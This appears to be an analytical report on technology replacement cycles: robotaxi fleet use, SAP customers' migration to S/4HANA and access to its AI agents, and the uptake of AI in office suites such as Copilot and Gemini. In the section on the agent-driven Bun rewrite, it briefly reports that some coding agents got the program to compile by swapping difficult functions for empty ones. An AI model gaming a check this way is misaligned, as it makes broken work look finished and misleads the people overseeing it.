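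Half a million rides a week across 4,000 cars is about 18 rides a day per car. If rides elsewhere are as long as in California, each car carries riders for about 76 miles a day, or 28,000 miles a year. Including empty miles, it drives about 53,000 miles a year.

A Waymo car therefore drives about five times as far in a year as a ten-year-old private car, or about three times as far counting only Waymo's miles with a passenger aboard. RethinkX forecast that 26 million robotaxis would provide 5.7 trillion passenger miles in 2030, or about 219,000 each. Even if every Waymo ride carried two people, each car would provide only about 55,000 a year. This estimate is probably a little low, because Waymo has been adding cars quickly and some of the 4,000 may not have been in full service, but only a very large correction would close the fourfold gap.

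The gap could narrow as the business matures. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have had more cars than it needed during a weak July and August, that it was using some cars to prepare for new areas, and that it was still recovering from a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. The share of miles with a passenger had earlier risen from 45% to about 58%. But some empty driving is unavoidable because a taxi has to reach its next customer. Empty miles also require labour. Waymo's remote staff helped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so their work increased as mileage rose, even though the number of rides fell by 3%.

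Heavy use shortens a taxi's replacement cycle. If a robotaxi lasts 500,000 miles, as Arbib and Seba assumed, one driven 53,000 miles a year would wear out in a little over nine years, about half the life of a typical American car. An improvement that needs new sensors would therefore spread through a robotaxi fleet about twice as fast as through private cars, and even faster while the fleet is growing.

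Waymo's riders travel about 110 million miles a year, counting one person per ride. That is less than 0.003% of the 4 trillion American passenger miles that Arbib and Seba used as their starting point. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each as busy as Waymo's current cars, would provide about 0.014%.

RethinkX's original dates were wrong. By 2026, robotaxis should have been well into their "mainstream adoption phase" and already providing more miles than private cars in the densest cities. Waymo did overtake Lyft in 2025 to become the second most popular ride-hailing service in San Francisco, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is impressive, but the city's ride-hailing market is much smaller than the total driving people do there.

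A defender could reply that the ten years have not begun, because regulators still approve robotaxis state by state and city by city. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties only in August 2026. RethinkX's *Transport-as-a-Service* still predicts 95% within ten years of approval, without giving a year. But no adoption figure can count against that forecast until someone specifies which approval starts the ten years. The strong form of the replacement hypothesis has the same weakness when nobody has named the platform.

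Robotaxis are also not yet cheap enough to make people give up their cars. The IEA reports that a robotaxi ride still costs more than an ordinary ride-hailing trip in both the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed. The cost of a Waymo car has fallen from more than $100,000 to around $70,000, and the Chinese company Baidu says it makes one for under $30,000. The IEA does not expect robotaxis to have much effect beyond ride-hailing before 2035. The estimates it collected for that year range from 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide, up from about 8,000 in 2025. If all 3 million were in the United States and as busy as Waymo's cars are now, they would provide about 2% of American passenger miles, or 4% with two people per ride.

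Waymo's growth is harder to reconcile with Litman's forecast that self-driving cars will provide 1 to 4% of travel in the 2030s. If Waymo's cars stay as busy as they are now and carry one person per ride, it would take about 1.4 million of them to provide 1% of American passenger miles. If Waymo grows fivefold in 14 months as planned and then keeps up that pace, it would have that many in early 2031, and Litman's forecast would soon be too low. If it grows by 50% a year, as its California rides did in the year to September, it would get there in about 2041. A company is unlikely to sustain the faster pace for four years, and Waymo's growth in California has slowed recently, with weekly rides in September only about 8% above their April peak.

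Litman's forecast is the safer guide to when most privately owned cars will drive themselves. It is a weaker guide to robotaxis, because their numbers depend on how many cars a few companies can buy, keep busy and get permission to run. A forecaster would learn more about robotaxis by tracking those companies' fleets and share of miles with a rider each quarter than by tracking the age of privately owned cars in the United States.

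## Core business software and the move to SAP S/4HANA

Large companies often keep their core business software for about as long as Americans keep a car on the road. This software, called an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, records a company's finances, purchases, stock, production and payroll in one database. When a warehouse clerk enters a delivery of 500 bolts, the system adds them to the stock, records what the company owes the supplier and lets the accounts department pay the invoice if it matches the order. An agent that pays invoices needs these records, so it has to come with the ERP system or connect to it.

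The German company SAP sells one of the most widely used ERP systems. According to *SAP 跪求客户搬家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, about 35,000 companies use the older version, ECC, and their systems have typically been running for 15 to 20 years. SAP released a successor, S/4HANA, in 2015. It now reserves most of its AI agents for customers who have moved to its cloud or promised to, which makes SAP a good test of the weak form of the replacement hypothesis.

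### What a migration involves

A firm moving from ECC to S/4HANA first has to prepare its data. For example, S/4HANA keeps customers and suppliers in a single kind of record, so a firm that buys from and sells to the same company has to merge the two entries. The firm also has to deal with its custom code, the programs it has added to the standard system. Some of them read database tables that S/4HANA has replaced, and others may no longer have users. According to Huxiu, an old system can also contain processes that dozens of departments have altered and links to other systems that nobody has fully documented.

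Staff then have to learn new screens and procedures. The last step is the cut-over, often done over a weekend, when the firm stops the old system, copies the latest balances and open orders into the new one, and starts it. If the copy misses an order that has been shipped but not billed, the customer may never get an invoice.

Huxiu reports that a migration takes 18 to 36 months and costs a mid-sized firm several million dollars or more, while a large multinational can spend up to a billion. *Half of Europe's SAP users are on a collision course* (2026) reports that most SAP migrations run over budget and schedule, and that Airbus may not finish by 2030. The benefits are harder to state. Ben McGrail of the consulting firm Xmateria told the magazine CIO that stalled projects often stop at the finance chief, who asks what the business will get for the money (*SAP’s AI offer to legacy customers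 comes with a catch* (2026)).

In the 1990s, economists found a similar delay among large computer users, who were slow to leave mainframes, the central machines that ran their accounts, even though networks of smaller computers had become much cheaper for the same computing power. Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein's *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996) attributes the delay to what it calls co-invention. Manufacturers had invented only part of what users needed, and each user had to invent its own programs and procedures to benefit from the new machines. An engineering office that used computers mainly for calculations could switch early because it had little to reinvent, while a bank whose branches and auditors relied on the mainframe's programs had far more to reinvent, even if it also had more to gain.

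Cheaper hardware does little to reduce the cost of co-invention, because most of that cost is the time of people who know the business. An SAP customer can avoid some of it by converting its ECC system in place and keeping its old processes, but the gains are then smaller, as they were with the motor in the Taftville basement.

### A deadline that SAP can move

SAP's mainstream maintenance covers bug fixes, security updates and changes in the law, such as new tax rules. For ECC it ends on 31 December 2027, according to Bühlmann's *SAP-Anwender fordern Wahlfreiheit und klaren Nutzen*. The date used to be 2025. Customers can buy extended support until 2030, for a surcharge that Huxiu puts at 2% a year. Forrester's *SAP Offers On-Prem ERP Customers Additional Three-Year Support Until 2033* reports that some can then get three more years on certain conditions. Rimini Street, another company,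 offers to support ECC until 2040 for less than half of SAP's annual fee, but its customers give up SAP's new AI features.

The year 2000 gave firms a fixed deadline. Many older programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so in January 2000 a program might have treated the year as 1900 and miscalculated what every customer owed. Firms could either pay programmers to fix the dates or replace the programs, and many replaced them with ERP systems. Purchases that might have been spread over a decade or more therefore happened within a few years. SAP's revenue grew by 62% in 1997 and 41% in 1998, but by only 18% in 1999, when it was too late to start a large project and finish it before the deadline. ERP systems were already becoming popular and many European firms were preparing for the euro, so the date problem wasn't the only cause of the boom.

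The 2027 deadline should produce a weaker wave. ECC will still run on 1 January 2028, and firms can pay SAP or Rimini Street to maintain it. Their planned switching dates are already spread over several years. DSAG (2026), the German-speaking SAP user group, surveyed 198 member companies between December 2025 and January 2026. Among those still planning to invest in ECC, 37% wanted to switch by the end of 2027, almost half by the end of 2030 and 4% by the end of 2033. Any replacement echoes from this wave should be weaker too.

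AI could also weaken the effect of a deadline. Finding every two-digit year in a million lines of code is tedious for people but well suited to coding agents. If a similar problem appeared now, more firms would probably repair their old programs instead of replacing them.

### How many customers have moved

The most widely quoted figure is 39%, which Gartner's *SAP S/4HANA adoption reaches 39% of ECC customers by Q4 2024* (2025) gives as the share of ECC customers who had bought an S/4HANA licence. Some of these customers may not have started using the software, but Huxiu reports 39% as the share who had moved, and *Half of Europe's SAP users are on a collision course* reports it as the share who had not moved. Taken at face value, 39% over about ten years means roughly 5% of the remaining customers bought a licence each year, close to the turnover rate of the American car fleet.

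Surveys from 2026 give higher figures. In SAPinsider's *ERP Migration and Transformation 2026* (March 2026), 55% of respondents had completed an S/4HANA deployment and 36% were still implementing it, evaluating it or building a case for it. SAPinsider points out that a firm that has completed a deployment may still be in transition, because large firms may run several ERP systems and move them one at a time.

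In DSAG's survey, 56% of respondents used S/4HANA on their own servers, 17% in a private cloud and 5% in a public cloud, while 54% still used ECC or SAP's older business suite. So at least 10% were running old and new systems side by side, and at most 46% had completely left the old ones. Firms that answer a user group's survey may be more interested in SAP's new products than the average customer.

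The share of DSAG respondents using the old systems fell from 68% in 2024 to 54% two years later. If it keeps falling by 7 percentage points a year, it will be 40% in January 2028, just after mainstream maintenance ends, and 19% in January 2031. If it instead keeps falling by the same proportion each year, it will be 43% and 30% on those dates. On these paths, between 35% and 56% of the firms now using the old systems would still have them in early 2031. Gartner's estimate is within that range. It expects more than 40% of ECC customers to be using the system for important parts of their business by 2030, according to Briefly's *SAP private cloud users face 10% renewal hikes, says Gartner*.

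### SAP's rules on who can have its agents

Installing S/4HANA doesn't by itself give a firm access to SAP's agents, because SAP has also tied them to the cloud. A company that spent three years moving to S/4HANA on its own servers can have no more access to the agents than one that stayed on ECC. This makes a large difference to a forecast, because in DSAG's survey 56% of companies ran S/4HANA on their own servers and at most 22% ran it in the cloud. Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, has said that about 60% of all SAP customers are not yet in the cloud, according to Traderzeitung's *SAP* (2026).

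SAP changed its strategy in October 2020 to steer customers towards the cloud, and in January 2021 it launched a migration programme called RISE. *SAP pivots toward AI upselling as cloud migration stumbles* (2026) reports that complexity, cost and scepticism among customers then slowed the programme. In 2023 SAP said its new AI functions would be for cloud customers only. DSAG objected that SAP had earlier promised not to limit improvements to the cloud, and called the decision a "180-degree turnaround" in a statement that TechTarget quoted.

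SAP relaxed its position somewhat at its annual conference in May 2026. SAP (2026) announced more than 50 assistants under the brand name Joule, which would direct over 200 specialised agents. It offered "select AI scenarios" to customers with ECC, or with S/4HANA on their own servers, if they committed to moving most of their systems to the cloud. SAP also told reporters that these customers would have to shift at least half of their maintenance spending to the cloud before they could switch on the assistants.

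| Customer's position | SAP assistants on offer since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public cloud contract (GROW) | The full range from the start |
| Private cloud contract (RISE) | Access to the range, with three assistants activated in the first year |
| ECC, or S/4HANA on own servers, with a commitment to move | A selection, once half of maintenance spending has moved to the cloud |
| ECC, or S/4HANA on own servers, with no commitment | None |

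SAP did not list the agents in that selection. According to SAPinsider, SAP executive Sebastian Steinhaeuser told analysts that Joule's agents would run in the cloud but that SAP would enable most of its tools on ECC for customers committed to moving. Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) calls the change SAP's largest concession to its existing customers in three years and attributes it to pressure from DSAG.

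In October Jens Hungershausen, chair of the SAP user group DSAG, argued that firms using S/4HANA on their own servers should get the new functions without a cloud contract, since SAP has promised to maintain that software until 2040 (Inside IT's *DSAG fordert Roadmaps statt KI-Visionen* (2026)). His successor, Thomas Henzler, repeated the demand in December, saying that SAP must not use contracts to withhold AI that would work on a customer's own servers. In DSAG's latest survey, 48% of companies ran SAP mainly on their own servers, 39% had a mixture and 11% relied mainly on the cloud (Inside IT's *SAP-Fachkräfte nicht bereit für die KI-Zukunft* (2026)).

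Sources disagree about how much of this tie is technical. The analyst Maribel Lopez told CIO that it is very difficult for any vendor to offer AI on a platform that was not designed for it. But MyWave, an SAP partner, says that its agents run directly on ECC without a migration. MyWave's chief executive is a former SAP president with a product to sell, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the agents work. It is better evidence that the obstacle is not purely technical. SAP's decision to let its own assistants work with ECC for customers who pay for the cloud also suggests this. SAP could drop a contractual condition of this kind much faster than its customers could replace 20,000 old ERP systems.

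SAP can also make it harder for other companies' agents to reach its systems. A policy introduced in the spring restricts outside programs to a published list of interfaces, according to *SAP's new API policy restricts AI access, draws customer criticism* (2026). In October SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said the company had an open strategy and its agent gateway let other vendors' agents connect (Tredger, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, 2026). The gateway could make the age of a firm's ERP system matter less, but only if SAP lets it work with older systems on reasonable terms.

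### How many customers use the agents

SAP publishes the number of agents it offers but not the share of customers using them. The closest figures come from DSAG's survey at the start of 2026, in which 43% of companies said they had implemented some use of AI. Of these, 77% had tools from other vendors in production and 3% had SAP's. About 65 of the 198 companies surveyed were therefore using other vendors' AI, and two or three were using SAP's.

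The cloud requirement doesn't explain most of that gap. Between 17% and 22% of respondents, or 34 to 44 companies, already had S/4HANA in the cloud. Even if every company using SAP's AI was among them, those users would make up less than a tenth of that group. Hungershausen noted that AI built into SAP's processes has to meet different requirements from a general-purpose language model, so the two percentages don't measure equally difficult projects. DSAG also blames complicated licences.

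The survey came before the announcements of May 2026, and SAP's agents have improved since. But Forrester found that most of the 224 agents and 51 assistants were at mixed stages of release, with some available only as previews. In October, SAP (2026) showcased customers including Novartis, whose procurement head described a recently launched pilot of one assistant. DSAG said the same month that it still lacked solid customer experience with Joule Work, SAP's new way of giving instructions to its software. Price may become another obstacle. According to Forrester, SAP is letting customers run agents free until the end of 2026 and had not disclosed what it would charge afterwards.

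Meanwhile, people are using AI to work on old SAP systems without waiting for SAP. In DSAG's December survey, 39% of members used AI tools for SAP-related tasks every day, although only 11% of companies relied mainly on the cloud. Writing and improving code was the task members most often expected AI to change. Much of this use is probably stand-alone adoption, and it shows that the ERP replacement cycle delays some kinds of AI much more than others.

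### Can AI shorten the cycle?

If agents could rewrite old software cheaply, the replacement cycle that slows their deployment would shorten. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed account of such a rewrite. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He wanted Rust because its compiler catches many of the memory errors that kept appearing in Bun.

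Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked on the rest at once. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. The first complete version did not work. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and kept correcting the program until it passed its whole test suite on six types of computer.

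The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The agents needed supervision, which one engineer provided. Early on, they interfered with each other's files. Later, some got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Each time, Sumner corrected the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

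Sumner had unusually good conditions, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used one of Anthropic's models before its release. But the result is in wide use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Willison also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages used to lock projects in but do so less and less.

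ERP customers are locked in by much more than a programming language. Bun's tests contain over a million checks of what the program should do, and they don't depend on the language it is written in. The agents could therefore make a change, check it and try again thousands of times without asking anybody. Firms rarely have such tests for their processes. Suppose an old program gives one customer a 4% discount that appears in no contract. The discount may be a mistake, or a sales manager may have promised it in 2011. An agent can find it in the code, but only someone at the firm can decide whether to keep it.

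The aims also differ, since Sumner wanted the new Bun to behave exactly like the old one, while a firm that moves to S/4HANA often wants to change how it works. An agent could replay last year's transactions through the old and new systems and compare the accounts, which would give the firm a partial test suite. Someone would still have to decide which differences were errors and which were improvements. Bun's port introduced 19 known faults despite its million checks, and the team has since fixed them all. A similar fault in an ERP system might pay a supplier twice.

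Comparable accounts of a completed ERP migration run by agents are hard to find. SAP says its new migration tools, which analyse the old system, correct custom code and run tests, can cut the effort by more than 35%. DSAG welcomed the tools but told Bühlmann in October that it had no customer reports to judge them by. Even if a 35% cut in effort shortened a project by the same proportion, one of 18 to 36 months would still take about 12 to 23 months.

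Cheaper migration could still persuade more firms to start. A firm would not move if migration cost $5 million and brought benefits of $400,000 a year for ten years, or $4 million in total. If agents cut the cost by 35%, to $3.25 million, moving would be worthwhile. But if the firm expected better agents to cut the remaining cost by 20% within a year, waiting that year would save it $650,000 and cost it only $400,000 in benefits. Ignoring interest and support fees, the firm would gain by waiting as long as the cost fell by more than about 12% a year. Rapid progress in coding agents could therefore delay migrations for a while before speeding them up.

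SAP's agents may also draw customers to the cloud. ERP Today's *RISE with SAP* reports a survey of 122 SAP professionals in which generative AI influenced the decisions of 43%, and the share fully live on the private cloud rose from 19% to 30% in a year. The approaching 2027 ECC deadline could have caused much of that rise. That deadline doesn't affect firms that already run S/4HANA on their own servers, so if many of them also start moving to the cloud, SAP's agents will be a more likely reason.

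## Office suites with AI included

A firm on SAP's old software may need up to three years of work before it can use SAP's newest agents. A firm that rents an office suite, a package of email, documents, spreadsheets and video meetings, doesn't have this wait, because the vendor runs the software, updates it continually and can offer an AI feature to every customer at almost the same time. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid business accounts, or seats, on Microsoft 365 alone. The nearest thing to a replacement cycle is the contract, which typically lasts three years for large customers, though they can add products before it ends.

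If old platforms were the main obstacle to AI, most of these accounts should have had it soon after launch. Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot, the suite's AI assistant, in November 2023. Three years later, about one seat in sixteen has it. Copilot costs extra, though, so the price could explain its slow start. Google has included AI in the price of its suite since 2025, so its suite is a better test of whether including AI leads people to use it.

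### Why vendors sell software in bundles

Bundling raises revenue because customers value products differently. Suppose an accountant would pay $90 a year for a spreadsheet and $30 for a word processor, and a lawyer would pay the reverse. A vendor that sells them separately earns the most, $180, by charging $90 for each. If it sells the pair for $120, both customers buy and it earns $240.

*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson 1997, final version 1999) showed that the gain from bundling can be very large when the bundle contains many products. A vendor can't predict what a customer would pay for one program, but it can predict fairly well what that customer would pay for many programs together, because the errors average out. For example, suppose each of 100 programs is worth between $0 and $10 to a customer, with every value equally likely and independent of the others. If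 the vendor sells the programs separately, the best price is $5 each, half the customers buy each program, and the vendor earns $250 per customer. The whole set is worth close to $500 to nearly everyone, so about 96% of customers would pay $450 for it, and the vendor would earn about $430 per customer.

Everyone who buys the bundle gets all 100 programs, including those worth a few cents to them. Bundle sales are therefore almost no guide to how much people use any one program.

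The argument for bundling works best when an extra copy costs almost nothing. If each program cost $6 per customer to supply, the bundle would cost $600 and be worth only $500. The vendor would earn more by selling each program separately for $8 to the fifth of customers who value it that highly. AI fits the low-cost condition less well because every request uses computing power. Summarising an email costs little, but an agent that works on a task for an hour can cost a lot, so a vendor has reason to include light use in the subscription and charge separately for heavy use.

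Bundling can also shut out rivals. Suppose a new company writes a word processor that the lawyer values at $100, against $90 for the old one. A lawyer who already owns the suite gains only $10 from switching, so the new company cannot charge more than $10. *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) showed that a company with market power in two products can bundle them to make entry harder for a rival with only one, without having to price either product low. *Competing Against Bundles* (Nalebuff) found that the seller's advantage grows with the size of the bundle, and gives this as one reason Microsoft Office beat established rivals in each component.

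Pooling buyers with different tastes probably explains less of the office suite's victory in the 1990s. Gandal et al., who studied the office software market of that decade, note that preferences for spreadsheets and word processors were positively correlated. If the people who want one product also want the other, a bundle does little to even out how much different buyers will pay. Even so, a firm whose suite includes a decent AI assistant will pay a rival only for the improvement.

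### Internet Explorer and Teams

In the mid-1990s, when most people used Netscape Navigator to browse the web, Microsoft began shipping its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. Explorer had overtaken Navigator by about 1999 and accounted for more than 90% of web browsing by the early 2000s. American courts found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by restricting how computer makers could promote Navigator. The courts never settled whether including the browser was illegal in itself.

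Explorer had also improved a great deal, so bundling wasn't the only reason it spread. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin later studied how new versions of browsers spread and found that distribution with new computers mattered more than technical improvement. Browser adoption therefore depended partly on how often people replaced their PCs.

Explorer then lost its users to Firefox and later to Google's Chrome, which overtook it in 2012. Explorer was on nearly every Windows PC throughout, but its share of browsing rose from a few percent to over 90% and then fell to almost nothing. Inclusion in Windows helped Explorer while it was good enough but did not keep people using it after it fell behind.

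Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace chat and meetings, had more lasting success. Microsoft added it to its business suites in 2017 at no extra charge, while Slack sold its competing chat program separately. In July 2019 Microsoft reported 13 million daily Teams users, against about 10 million for Slack. Slack replied that users at its paying customers stayed connected for nine hours a day and actively used it for about 90 minutes. Microsoft counted anyone who had taken one deliberate action that day, such as sending a message or joining a meeting, so its figure did not measure how long people used Teams.

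The pandemic then increased Teams' daily users to 145 million by April 2021. Bundling doesn't fully explain that growth either, because Zoom, which came with no office suite, grew from 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million four months later. Zoom counts a person once for every meeting, so its numbers aren't comparable with those for Teams. Microsoft's figures showed that many people used Teams, but not how many would have chosen it at a separate price or how many had stopped using Slack.

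Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020. In 2024 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Microsoft had given Teams an unfair advantage in distribution, because customers who wanted the suite had no choice about taking Teams. By then Microsoft had started to sell suites without it. In September 2025 the Commission closed the case without a fine and made Microsoft's promises legally binding. For seven years, Microsoft must sell versions without Teams for €1 to €8 less per user a month and let customers on long contracts switch to them. For ten years, it must help rival products work with Office and let customers take their Teams data elsewhere.

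The settlement came eight years after Microsoft added Teams to the suite, when most customers already had it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) gives the last official count of Teams users as 320 million a month, in October 2023, and notes that the suite has gained about 50 million seats since. Teams had roughly 80 users for every 100 paid seats at the time of that count, although some of the users were probably guests or on free accounts.

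The spread of Teams is a weak basis for forecasting the adoption of AI assistants, because Copilot lacks two features that helped Teams spread. Teams cost nothing extra, and its users brought in others through invitations. A manager who scheduled one meeting in Teams could bring in a dozen colleagues. Copilot costs extra, and using it to draft one person's emails gives nobody else a reason to open it.

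### Copilot's seats, prices and agents

Microsoft first disclosed its number of paid Copilot seats in January 2026, reporting 15 million out of 450 million seats. The 15 million excluded consumer subscriptions and the free Copilot Chat available to business customers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). The count reached 20 million in April, and Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million in July. It gave no new Copilot total in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Thirty million is 6.4% of the latest overall seat count.

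That share probably understates Copilot's progress among office workers. Microsoft says most of the recent growth in seats comes from small businesses and frontline staff, such as nurses and shop workers, who spend less of the day on documents and email.

Copilot would reach half of all seats in 2031 if it keeps gaining 10 million seats a quarter, as it did from April to July, or by early 2028 if the count keeps doubling every six months, as it did from January to July. One reason to doubt the faster path is that large customers tend to sign in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June, to get discounts (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*, 2026).

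The list price of Microsoft 365 Copilot is $30 per user a month on top of the suite. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent research firm, reported in April that many customers were paying 20 to 40% less, or $18 to $24. Businesses with up to 300 seats can buy Copilot Business, which Microsoft launched in December 2025 at $21. In July 2026, the list price of the suite itself rose from $36 to $39 for the common E3 plan and from $57 to $60 for the fuller E5 plan.

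In May 2026 Microsoft also launched E7, a $99 bundle of E5, Copilot, the Entra security products and Agent 365, which lets a firm keep track of its agents. E5 and Copilot alone cost $90 at list prices, so a firm that wants both can get the other two products for $9 more. Customers bought millions of E7 seats within two months, and the accounting firm EY took 400,000. A security chief who chooses E7 for Entra also buys Copilot for every employee covered, whether or not they asked for it.

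Copilot began as a chat assistant and now includes agents. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) told investors that agent mode, which plans and makes a series of changes to a file, had become the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Copilot Cowork, which completes multi-step tasks using a worker's own files and messages, became generally available in June. Microsoft also introduced Autopilots, agents that run for long periods without supervision.

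Microsoft added usage-based billing to Cowork in July, and from December 1 it is on by default for Copilot Business. Millward reports a default limit of 4,000 credits per user a month, which the resellers who manage these accounts can set to zero. The economics of bundling would lead one to expect this split, with cheap requests included in the subscription and expensive agents billed by use. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the IT department usually pays for the subscription, while other departments pay for metered use out of their own budgets. A metered charge is better evidence of deployment than a seat, because it appears only after someone has set an agent to work.

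### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google took the opposite course. Until January 2025, firms on Google Workspace paid at least $20 extra per user a month for Gemini, Google's AI. Google then included Gemini in its business and enterprise plans and raised their prices. The Business Standard plan rose from $12 to $14, which was still less than the $32 that firms had been paying for the plan and the add-on. Firms that had never wanted Gemini now received it and paid $2 more.

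The change makes sense if few customers had bought the add-on. A $2 rise for everyone brings in as much as a $20 add-on that one customer in ten buys, before computing costs and assuming that hardly anyone leaves. Copilot, which has a higher list price, has not reached one seat in ten after three years.

It also put AI into the accounts of millions of firms within months, without any of them buying it. Google's figures for subsequent use are harder to interpret. In April 2025 the company said that Workspace was providing business users with more than 2 billion AI "assists" a month. That could mean 10 million people averaging 200 a month or 100 million averaging 20. In July it said that over 50 million people had used AI meeting notes in its video service in June. One participant can switch the notes on for a whole meeting, so some of the 50 million may only have received them.

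Neither figure gives the share of paying users who rely on Gemini, and neither has a matching figure from before the change. Google's experience shows that including a feature in a suite can very quickly extend it from a minority of accounts to nearly all of them, but it is much weaker evidence that use grew as a result.

### The randomised trial of Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what people do with included AI. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth is at Harvard Business School. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a random half of them Copilot, which they could use or ignore. Microsoft's programs recorded what both groups did, and the researchers compared how habits changed among workers with Copilot and their colleagues without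 it.

Over 90% of the workers with access used Copilot at least once in six months. In the first weeks 55% used it, but in the last two months only about 37% did in any given week. The median worker used it in 39% of weeks, and 1.6% used it every week.

Use varied far more between firms than between industries. Workers used the AI in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm accounted for about a quarter of the variation in use, while earlier habits with email, meetings and documents accounted for about an eighth. Every firm had the same product, so the age of the software cannot explain the twelvefold gap. The researchers suspect that training and management explain it, but they could not observe either. This is close to a test of whether equipment or organisation matters more, and the results favour organisation.

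Workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial, and access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. The saving was an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%, for workers who became regular users because they had access, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half the weeks. They replied to about as many conversations as before.

The second estimate, 3.6 hours, is the average saving divided by the share of workers who became regular users because of their access, about 36%. It assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they saved a little, 3.6 hours is too high, so a firm that plans to give Copilot to everyone should expect a saving closer to 1.3 hours. Microsoft cites a trial by NHS England, part of the British health service, that found a saving of 43 minutes a day. The email saving for regular users is also 43 minutes a day over a five-day week, but the average email saving for everyone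 with access was about 15 minutes.

Workers used Copilot most in Teams, often for summaries, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. They did not complete more documents either. Regular users finished co-authored documents about 25% sooner, saving three days on a typical twelve, though this estimate comes from only 1,910 workers. They took as long as before to finish documents they wrote alone.

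Dillon and colleagues' explanation is that people can change how they handle an inbox on their own, but shortening meetings requires everyone to agree. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. The researchers found no significant difference in effects for workers with more such colleagues, although even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access on average.

The trial measured time spent in programs, not the quality or amount of work, so it is unclear whether an hour saved in Outlook went to something useful. Weekly use could well be higher today, because Copilot is much better and people are more used to AI. But the firms in the trial had volunteered to be early adopters, and staff may be less enthusiastic at firms that buy seats for everyone. If 37% of the 30 million seats were in use in a given week, about 11 million people would be using Copilot, or 2.4%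 of Microsoft 365's paid seats.

### Reading the companies' figures

Vendors publish many numbers about AI in office suites, and most of them leave out the one a forecaster needs.

| Microsoft's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 900 million monthly users of AI features (October 2025) | People who used any AI function in any Microsoft product | How many used an assistant or agent |
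| 150 million monthly Copilot users (October 2025) | All Copilots, including those for consumers and programmers | How many were in the office suite |
| Over 30 million paid seats (July 2026) | Licences that customers bought | How many people use them |
| Over 50 billion audited interactions (July 2026) | Entries in a compliance log | How many a person asked for |
| Over 50 million registered agents (October 2026) | Agents listed in Agent 365 | How many do useful work |
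| Daily Copilot users up nearly 50% in a quarter (October 2026) | Growth | The number it started from |

Microsoft (2025) gave the first two figures on the same earnings call, and one is six times as large as the other. The audited interactions include automatic events, such as Word summarizing a document when someone opens it, so a worker who never looks at the summary still adds to the count.

Microsoft defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, which requires little use from each person. If every worker had an independent 40% chance of using Copilot in any given week, about 87% would use it at least once in four weeks. A customer could therefore pass the 80% mark with weekly use no higher than in the trial.

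Outside estimates of Copilot adoption are lower. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reported in early July that fewer than 4.5% of commercial customers paid for Copilot and that far fewer returned to it weekly. The first number was out of date by the end of that month. The second may be too, because daily users reportedly rose fivefold over the year to October, but without a starting number nobody outside Microsoft can tell how far out of date it is.

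A seat is especially weak evidence when one decision covers a whole workforce. In July Microsoft named HSBC, which had committed to 200,000 Copilot seats, and ten organisations that had each bought at least 60,000. Those eleven purchasing decisions account for at least 800,000 seats, from which a forecaster can infer that eleven managements expect Copilot to be worth having. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that success depends more on intense use than on the number of seats.

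### The slow steps that inclusion removes

Defenders of bundling can reply that low use of an included product is still better than no access to a separate one. A firm that wants an agent from a new supplier has to negotiate a contract, have lawyers check what happens to its data, and have its security staff decide whether to let the agent into company systems. That can take months, and some firms never finish. The office suite's vendor already stores the firm's email and documents under an approved contract, and its agents can work within the permissions each employee already has.

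An agent included in an office suite can have more users than a stand-alone agent, even if a smaller share of the people who have it use it. If a third of firms approve a stand-alone agent within a year and 60% of their staff use it every week, it reaches 20% of all workers. If another vendor includes its agent for everyone and 25% use it weekly, that agent has more users, even though it looks less popular in every firm that has both.

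Microsoft says customers now get from deployment to high usage in days rather than months. This supports the reply, subject to the reservations about the 80% mark, but it covers only the steps after a customer has decided to buy.

Including AI in an office suite shortens the security review but does not always remove it. Copilot can find any file that an employee has permission to open, and many firms have been careless about permissions because nobody used to come across the files. If an administrator discovers that any employee could ask for a summary of the salary spreadsheet, they may well leave Copilot off until the permissions are fixed.

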